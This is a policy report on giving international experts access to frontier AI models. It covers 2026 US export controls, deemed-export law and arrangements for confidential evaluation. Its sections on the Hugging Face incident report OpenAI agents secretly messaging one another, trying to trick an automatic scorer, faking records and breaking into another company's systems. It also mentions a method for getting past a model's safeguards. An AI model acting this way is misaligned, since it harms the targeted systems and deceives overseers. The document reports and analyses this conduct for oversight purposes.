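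Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is hard to reconcile with an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

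The letter also gave no details of the security concern behind it, and the two sides later described that concern very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises David Sacks's account of the government's position. Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable.

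Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to find flaws in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. According to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models*, Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to assess Amazon's report, concluded that Fable had done ordinary defensive work.

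S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Kessler gave no details, so outsiders have mainly Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

The dispute was about what users could do with the models, and neither side suggested that anyone had tried to steal weights or training methods. The order is therefore weak evidence that Washington sees foreign experts as likely spies, but much better evidence that it will keep foreigners, including friendly ones, from even using a model. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied institutes.

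### Reactions and the end of the order

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss of the models created uncertainty among allies and left them with less to defend their networks. A few days after the loss, European leaders met President Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at a G7 summit in France. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that they did not discuss the directive at the summit, but argues that the episode strengthened the case for countries to build their own models. The European Commission had just announced a plan for technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies was planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model, though RUSI does not show that the directive caused either plan.

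The order also faced opposition inside the United States. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same ability and what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether the department had skipped a legally required consultation. More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter warning that the order took the best tools away from defenders. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

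The government began to retreat on 26 June, when Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Reddie (2026). So a Chinese citizen working for an approved American company could apparently use Mythos 5 again, while a Canadian whose employer was not on the list could not.

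The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the filter. The company also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research, but it made no comparable promise to foreign governments.

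### When showing someone a model counts as an export

Under the US deemed-export rule, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release to include visual inspection and spoken or written exchanges. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, gives demonstrations, briefings and site visits as examples. A foreign panel member who read a controlled manual in a supervised room in San Francisco could therefore receive an export even without taking notes.

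The deemed export rule does not apply to naturalised US citizens or permanent residents, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* also lists people with protected immigration status as exempt. The exemption depends on an expert's legal status, so a post at an American university makes no difference.

| Panel member reading controlled technology in the United States | Country that receives the export | Licence for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 under the original June letter |
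|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident | None | Not needed |
| Chinese citizen on a visa at a US university | China | Needed |
| Canadian citizen visiting from Toronto | Canada | Needed |
| Chinese citizen visiting from Beijing | China | Needed |

Outside a special order like the one in June, whether the developer needs a licence depends on what it shows.

Model weights fit the law most easily because, as Rozenshtein points out, they are the technology itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added some weights to the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The change deleted the list's entry for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting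 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An item that is not on the list can still be subject to the export regulations, but BIS's *Part 734* makes clear that this alone does not mean it needs a licence. Most unlisted technology needs one only if the destination is under embargo, the recipient is on a blacklist or the intended use is forbidden. As of December 2026, no entry on the list requires a developer to get a licence before showing its model's weights to a Chinese citizen.

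The regulations can cover unpublished know-how, but the control list likewise has no entry for AI training methods. It does cover technology for advanced chips, so a developer might need a licence to show a Chinese citizen how it designed its own chips.

A test score is probably not "technology" in the legal sense, because nobody needs it to develop or use a controlled product, but the model's answers on the test might be. Just Security argues that frontier models can probably generate information that the United States already controls, including technical data about weapons. If a test record contained such information, a developer could need permission to show it, even if the model itself was uncontrolled.

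The separate rules for military technology are also stricter about nationality. According to Boston College, they count every country where a person has ever held citizenship. If a developer showed weapons data to a panel member who had given up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian, that would be an export to both China and Canada. Under the ordinary rules, it would be an export to Canada alone.

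Export controls are least clear on the use of a model over the internet. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked the power to control it.

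The government's best counterargument is that access gives away part of the technology, because users can distill the model. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

### What a developer would need to do for a panel

Before showing anything to a panel member from China, a US developer would need to check whether the material was on the control list and whether the member or their employer was on a US blacklist. It would also have to consider where the information might end up, because it would need a licence even for unlisted technology if it knew the technology was going to Chinese military intelligence. The developer would rarely know this about a visiting professor, though it would find the possibility hard to rule out.

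The same questions apply to a member from an allied state, though a refusal is usually less likely. A US citizen at an American university could read the material in the United States without a licence, but might need one to tell the rest of the panel about it. The developer would therefore have to plan for everyone who would hear about it, including officials and secretariat staff.

These rules exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A panel's final report would be exempt as published information. The confidential material behind it probably would not be exempt. Researchers generally lose the fundamental-research exemption when they accept secrecy for commercial or security reasons, and a developer would insist on secrecy before showing a panel anything valuable.

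Even where the written rules require no licence, a developer would be wise after June to get written approval before a panel's visit. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they do not cooperate. He also said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. BIS alone can therefore stop a visit quickly. The US government, which voted against the UN panel in February, might not give a developer written approval.

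### Who gets access from the companies

Companies were limiting access to frontier models before the government ordered one of them to. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. On 2 June it announced wider access, which RUSI interprets as partly an attempt to make amends with European organisations. The same day, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework that asks developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Officials could have a model for up to 30 days and then help choose "trusted partners" for early access. RUSI notes that the threshold for including a model in the framework is classified.

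The executive order and the June letter shifted access towards US organisations. In early July, after the export controls had ended, Mythos 5 was still available only to vetted US organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating to restore access for its foreign partners. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were.

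Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China or Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies more than half owned by organisations from such countries, wherever those companies operate. Neither rule was written with a UN panel in mind, but the first means that panel members in Beijing or Moscow cannot properly open the ordinary accounts that give their colleagues black-box access. A developer could fix this by creating supervised accounts for 40 named people. It would already know their nationalities, whereas in June Anthropic had to sort a vast number of strangers by nationality.

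Among foreign government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute has the clearest record of early access to American models, including Fable. Singapore's institute tested a Google model inside an enclave, but that model was already on sale. There is no public record of an American developer giving a Chinese institute access to an unreleased model.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do this. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. The Act could also conflict with American law. If the Office had demanded access to Fable in mid-June, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply.

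### China's secrecy and its open models

China also worries that its experts might reveal confidential information. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for this reason. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met.

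If that instruction applied to a Chinese panel member, even one with no wish to spy might have to tell officials about a confidential visit, in breach of the panel's secrecy agreement. Refusing could be risky. An American host would want to settle this with Beijing in advance, or else show Chinese members only what it was prepared for the Chinese government to know.

Beijing, in turn, distrusts American access and technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the chip maker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its products, which Nvidia denied. Before talks with the United States in September 2026, China's state broadcaster argued in a post that Washington should investigate its own companies and have them audited by outsiders before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. Observers took the post as a statement of conditions. The Center for American Progress's *The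 U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says these demands have mostly been met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires independent audits from 2028. That assessment is generous, since audits that start in 2028 cannot help a panel now.

Despite this secrecy, outsiders can examine many of the best Chinese models far more closely than their American rivals, because the developers publish the weights. Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights 11 days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put it within one generation of the American frontier. American and Chinese members of a panel could study the model together without asking Moonshot or either government. US export rules don't cover published weights. CAISI has already tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

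This lets a panel look inside Chinese models but not the strongest American ones, which are the most likely to have new dangerous abilities. A panel that relied on what it could inspect might report more flaws in Chinese systems simply because it could look for them there, and Chinese members would have good reason to object.

The openness may not last. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including models with downloadable weights. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. Those figures cover only one platform, but they suggest how much foreign influence China could lose by restricting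 exports. Restrictions would affect only future models, and a panel could keep its own copies of current ones to study.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had different aims for their September talks. The United States wanted to discuss cooperation against AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that companies in both countries police themselves and share information. The Center for American Progress also describes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

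Joint testing is the only idea in these exchanges that would clearly involve access to models, and Bucknall and colleagues considered it one of the riskier forms of cooperation. The proposal did not settle whose models the two countries would test, or where. They could begin with published Chinese weights at little risk to either side, but testing an unreleased American model would raise all the problems of a panel visit.

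The Center for American Progress suggested a more modest start, in which American officials would brief their Chinese counterparts on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and then take questions. This would resemble giving a panel a confidential report without access to the model. The Americans could choose which details to share. The briefing would be about loss of control, and each country gains if the other avoids an accident of that kind.

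After the U.S. and Chinese presidents met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel lets one government warn the other, but the sender decides what to disclose and the receiver cannot check it.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. It also reports that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*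 (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

No public account of these contacts mentions letting either country's experts examine the other's closed models. But the talks make such access somewhat easier to negotiate, because the two governments now have a forum where either could propose it.

### How fixed these limits are

American export policy on AI models has changed direction several times in less than two years. The government added some model weights to its export control list in January 2025 and gave up enforcing that rule four months later. In June 2026 it restricted even the use of two models, then exempted selected organisations after 14 days and lifted the order after 18 days. In November it removed weights from the list while tightening its controls on chips. A panel should not assume that any of these positions is permanent.

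When American developers share an unreleased model with a government, they still start with their own. The UK's institute is the foreign body most clearly known to have also had access. Neither the end of the June order nor the removal of weights from the control list led any American developer to announce access for Chinese experts. The main obstacle is therefore probably a political and commercial judgement about China, which changing export rules would not remove.

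The barrier looks negotiable for experts from allied countries. The exemption of 26 June shows that the US government can approve a list of organisations within two weeks and include their foreign staff. It could do the same for an evaluation team or for named members of a panel. But those organisations were American, with contracts and assets subject to US courts, so their approval is only a partial precedent for a body that answers to the UN.

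A panel would also need some protection against suddenly losing access. An assessment might take several months, so a letter like the one in June could stop it halfway through. Written permission for a single assessment, with an agreed end date, would be easier for a government to grant than a standing right of access, and would give the panel time to finish.

Developers face the opposite problem, because they cannot reverse a disclosure when policy tightens. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening, but the order would have come too late to protect a training method if the company had explained it to 40 people that morning.

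## Ways to inform a panel without giving every member access

A panel can learn about unpublished material without seeing it if someone who has seen it reports back. Five arrangements are possible, and they differ in who sees the secrets and how much the panel has to take on trust.

| Arrangement | Who sees confidential material | Leak it prevents | Leak it leaves open | What the panel cannot check |
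|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence only | Nobody on the panel's behalf | Any leak through the panel | Theft from the developer | Anything developers keep to themselves |
| A national institute or evaluator tests and reports | Its own staff | Panel members passing on raw material | Leaks by its staff; hints in what it publishes | Whether the evidence supports the findings |
| Allied institutes share among themselves | Staff in several friendly states | Direct disclosure to a rival's experts | A break-in at the least secure institute | The evidence, and what the allies agreed to leave out |
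| A vetted subgroup of the panel | Perhaps five members | Leaks by the other members | Leaks by the five | The other members cannot check what the five tell them |
| A joint facility for rivals | Experts from both sides | One-sided exposure | Each side learning from the other; tampering with shared equipment | Systems that either side leaves at home |

### Public evidence only

Both existing panels work from sources that readers can look up. This gives members no confidential information to leak, and Chinese and American members start with the same material.

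The weakness of relying on published results is that developers choose what to publish. If a company runs ten safety tests and publishes only the six with reassuring results, the panel cannot tell that four are missing. An outside evaluator who has been inside the company can partly fill this gap, and the UN panel has already relied on one.

### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN panel's brief on the incident, published on 21 September, drew on the companies' own disclosures and on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

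METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as set, and they were looking for clues about the automatic scorer so they could trick it.

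The team saw far more than it could publish:

| Material | What METR saw | What METR published |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' messages | More than 70,000 messages and files | Totals, categories and examples |
| Records of the agents' work, with their raw chain of thought | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said were unredacted | Up to 30 verbatim snippets, with others paraphrased |
| The unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents | No access; OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it | A description, without some details of its training and use |
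| OpenAI's researchers | Conversations with nine of them | What METR learned from them, after OpenAI's review |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could state whether a removal mattered. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The panel could therefore rely on those conclusions fairly safely, within their scope.

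METR's investigation didn't cover the whole incident. OpenAI set the period for it as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes events from May to July, including damage to OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff revealed the May date at the Black Hat security conference. METR did not investigate the events of May or the extent of the damage at OpenAI, so the panel relied mainly on OpenAI's account of both.

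METR also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The panel explains in its brief how training can lead to misaligned goals, but METR's investigation gave the panel no independent evidence of how this model had acquired them.

METR was able to check whether OpenAI had given it a fair selection of records. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI ran a simpler search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had left out agents responsible for a fifth of the messages, about 20 of the 100 would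 have had no traceable author. The check is imperfect because OpenAI also supplied the messages.

The panel's members could not have repeated METR's work with the same records alone. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 3 million, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 90,000 words a day would need 25 days to read one transcript. Forty people would need more than two years to read all 1,300. METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture.

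The lack of access matters more in a dispute over what the agents' words mean. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives, for example when it stated that some agents willingly risked their own reward for the benefit of the group. The panel had explained that such words were shorthand for observable behaviour, but the critics think it did not keep to this. Panel members could test the statement by reading the text around such passages in a sample of transcripts, but they have only METR's excerpts and paraphrases. The transcripts would not settle the critics' larger complaint that the panel should have paid more attention to the company's legal responsibility.

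### When the evaluator cannot publish its evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published that November, gives a panel much less information. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR reviewed staffing, computing power, staff surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

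METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

Most of the evidence that could help a panel decide which of these figures to believe is secret. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But it adds that much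 of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so a panel has to trust METR's interpretation as well as its facts.

The two investigations probably differed more because of their subjects than because of the company. Anthropic had also taken part, with Google, Meta and OpenAI, in an earlier METR study of the risk that AI agents inside a developer might escape its control. The resulting report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), found that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. A developer can describe how its agents misbehaved without revealing how to build them, but to explain why its research is getting faster, it may have to describe its methods, which are algorithmic secrets.

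Anthropic defends this arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. In October 2026, it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

An evaluator with this access can contradict the developer in public, and doing so is better evidence of independence than a contract clause. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

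A panel that relies on an outside evaluator's report is relying on an organisation that needs the developer's goodwill, because the developer still decides whether to let the evaluator back in. METR acknowledges that while drafting the OpenAI report, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of its decisions. It stands by its conclusions.

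### Sharing among allied institutes

Government institutes can compare their results, so a panel does not have to depend on a single tester. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results afterward. Each government could compare the other's findings with its own, which it could not have done by reading a company's report.

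In an answer to MPs on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister said that the British institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. An American order like the one in June 2026 could interrupt this early access.

A wider network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, but a few months later it announced its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In its first joint exercise, the network tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta had already published the weights, so the members had no confidential model to protect.

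*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for what the American and British institutes should tell the rest of this network. An institute would withhold any kind of information from the network if a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security, or if the information includes a company's sensitive research or other property. It might still share that information with a trusted ally. It would share information that raises neither concern with the network, and decide unclear cases individually.

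| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the network by default |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Results of pre-release tests, once the model is on sale | The same results before release |
| Testing software | Detailed test methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Risk estimates and forecasts | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |
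| Lessons from running an institute | Preliminary safety research | Weights, private datasets and algorithmic secrets |

Thurnherr calls the framework provisional, and its categories are broad. For example, "evaluation results" covers both tests of whether a model gives false answers and tests related to biological weapons, which raise more concerns. The framework also reflects the interests of the two institutes, which could lose the companies' cooperation if they shared too much.

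Thurnherr proposes withholding results from other friendly institutes until a model is released. The proposal does not deal with a panel that includes rivals, but an institute that followed it would be unlikely to give results to Chinese or Russian experts any earlier. The panel would get standards and methods first, and findings about hazardous capabilities late or not at all. Standards are the easiest to provide, and the British minister said the institute would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

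Sharing among allies also gives attackers more targets. If ten institutes held the same confidential file and each had an independent 2% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in that year would be about 18%. If the allies all adopt the same tests, they may all miss the same danger, a problem Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture". A panel that saw ten institutes agree might not know that they had all used the same method.

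### A small vetted subgroup

A panel could instead choose a few members to see confidential material and advise the rest. A group of five is easier to supervise than a group of 40 and less likely to leak. Hans Blix applied a stricter version of this at UNMOVIC, where he let only two people see all the incoming intelligence.

It is difficult to decide who should vet the subgroup. If the host government does it, other members may see the subgroup as the host's choice. If every government has a veto, the United States and China might exclude each other's candidates, leaving each without a citizen of its own to vouch for the evidence, as with the right to refuse inspectors. Including one American and one Chinese member would solve that problem but bring back the espionage and leakage risks that the subgroup was meant to reduce.

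Members outside the subgroup would have to sign a report that depended on evidence they had never read. The subgroup could partly address this by publishing a statement under its members' names, modeled on METR's redaction statements, on whether the confidential evidence supported the panel's conclusion, whether the host had removed anything important, and whether any of the five members disagreed. A Chinese member could then warn readers by refusing to sign, without revealing a secret.

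Even friendly legislators are struggling to get this kind of access. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

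The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne (2026) argued that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That argument applies equally to a panel's subgroup. But if Anthropic refused a committee of British legislators a second time, a subgroup with a Chinese member would be unlikely to get the same document.

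### A joint facility for rivals

In every arrangement so far, only one side discloses information. In a joint facility, an American and a Chinese developer would each bring a model for experts from both countries to test, and the panel would receive the results. Each side would have a reason to protect the other's secrets because its own would be exposed too.

Nuclear testing provides a precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify the limit on test size set by a treaty that came into force in 1990. But the scientists were measuring one quantity, and both countries had been testing bombs for decades, whereas an AI facility would be examining abilities that one side might not yet have.

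The exchange has to be roughly equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side values a better understanding of the risks at 3 units. If each model also reveals secrets worth 5 units to the other side, the gains and losses from those secrets cancel out and both sides come out 3 units ahead. But if the American model reveals 10 units and the Chinese model only 4, China comes out 9 units ahead, while the United States gains 7, loses 10, and should refuse.

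An equal exchange of model access between the United States and China is hard to arrange. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so access to a Chinese model may show American experts little that they couldn't learn by downloading it. China would have to offer something else, such as an unreleased model or training records. Either country might also withhold its best system. The panel could report on the two models it was given, but not on whether they were each country's most dangerous.

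A joint facility also carries the risk of tampering that Bucknall and colleagues describe. The threat of retaliation deters a partner only if the victim would find out, so it does not solve this problem. A facility could first test its procedures on published models, with little at stake.

### Three positions on deep access

One position is that deep multinational access is unacceptable. The US government comes closest to this position in practice. It voted against the UN panel, though not over espionage, and in June it barred foreigners from using two models. The best argument for the position is that nobody can undo a leak and the leading country has the most to lose. Daley's doubts about filtering secrets out of inspections also support it.

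The argument for refusing all access is strong for weights and training methods. It is much weaker for records of what misbehaving agents did, because OpenAI has already let outsiders read more than a thousand such records and publish excerpts.

**Access should be given at the national or allied level.** Thurnherr's proposal supports this, as does the way the British government and Anthropic work now, though Anthropic relies on private evaluators as well as government institutes. A national body can vet its staff and stay long enough to understand what it sees. METR planned a two-day first visit to OpenAI, and its investigation became much more complete because the team went back twice. Panel members with full-time jobs in other countries would struggle to do the same.

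Under this position, the developer or its government still controls what the panel hears. Voluntary access also depends on the developer's good faith. METR used unredacted drafts and unpublished evidence for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

Access is feasible for selected questions under safeguards. Several researchers support parts of this position, though none argues for giving the UN panel a general right of access. Guest and Williams list lower-risk subjects for Americans and Chinese to discuss. Trask and colleagues have shown that secure enclaves can work for a closed model. The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack.

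The best argument for supervised access is that the danger depends on what the panel asks. To see how agents had justified an attack, members could read selected transcripts in a supervised room, under rules like the managed access of chemical inspections. They would not need to know how OpenAI had trained the model. The main objection is that a member who reads that an agent tried to fake its own records will naturally ask what in its training rewarded that, and OpenAI has treated some of the model's training as a secret. No one has tried such a visit with experts from rival states, so it isn't known whether a host could answer the panel's first questions without being drawn into revealing training secrets.

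### Would a rival believe a national institute?

The main objection to keeping access at national level is that other governments may not believe findings they cannot check. For example, an American institute might report that a new training method teaches models to hide their aims, and urge every developer to avoid it. Chinese officials might initially put the chance that this danger is real at 30%, and expect the institute to report it 90% of the time if it is real.

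Their conclusion depends on how often they expect false alarms. If they think the institute is honest and would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time, the report should raise their estimate from 30% to about 89%. If they suspect a trick to slow Chinese developers down, and put the chance of a false alarm at 60%, the same report should raise it only to about 39%, so even a true warning would have little effect.

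A government is more likely to believe a rival's report that damages the rival's own companies than one that flatters them. The Hugging Face attack embarrassed a leading American developer, which gives Beijing less reason to think that Washington invented it. The attack also had a second source, because Hugging Face, the victim, reported when it had cut the agents off, and that date matches METR's transcripts.

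Chinese researchers could also test the central finding themselves, without OpenAI's model or its transcripts. They could give their own agents impossible hacking exercises and a shared store of software, and see whether the agents began to exchange messages and cheat. A positive result would be more convincing than any American report, though a negative one would not prove METR wrong, since their models may differ. An institute that wants a rival to believe it should therefore publish enough of its method for others to repeat the test. Thurnherr's caution about detailed methods applies mainly to tests of dangerous skills, where the instructions could help someone misuse a model.

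When a finding is about one company's secrets, nobody else can repeat the test. A Chinese official could read METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, for example, as a boast or as support for the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive has called for. Both suspicions would be unfair to METR, which disclosed its uncertainty and the redactions, but it cannot disprove them with the evidence it was allowed to publish. British legislators cannot check the estimate either.

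Giving access to only a few panel members could help more with checking a company's records than with confirming an estimate of its progress. One Chinese and one American member could repeat METR's check on 100 messages at OpenAI's offices and each tell their own government whether the records matched the report. They would learn little about how to train a model. To confirm the estimate of Anthropic's progress, however, they would have to read the evidence that Anthropic withheld because it could help a competitor.
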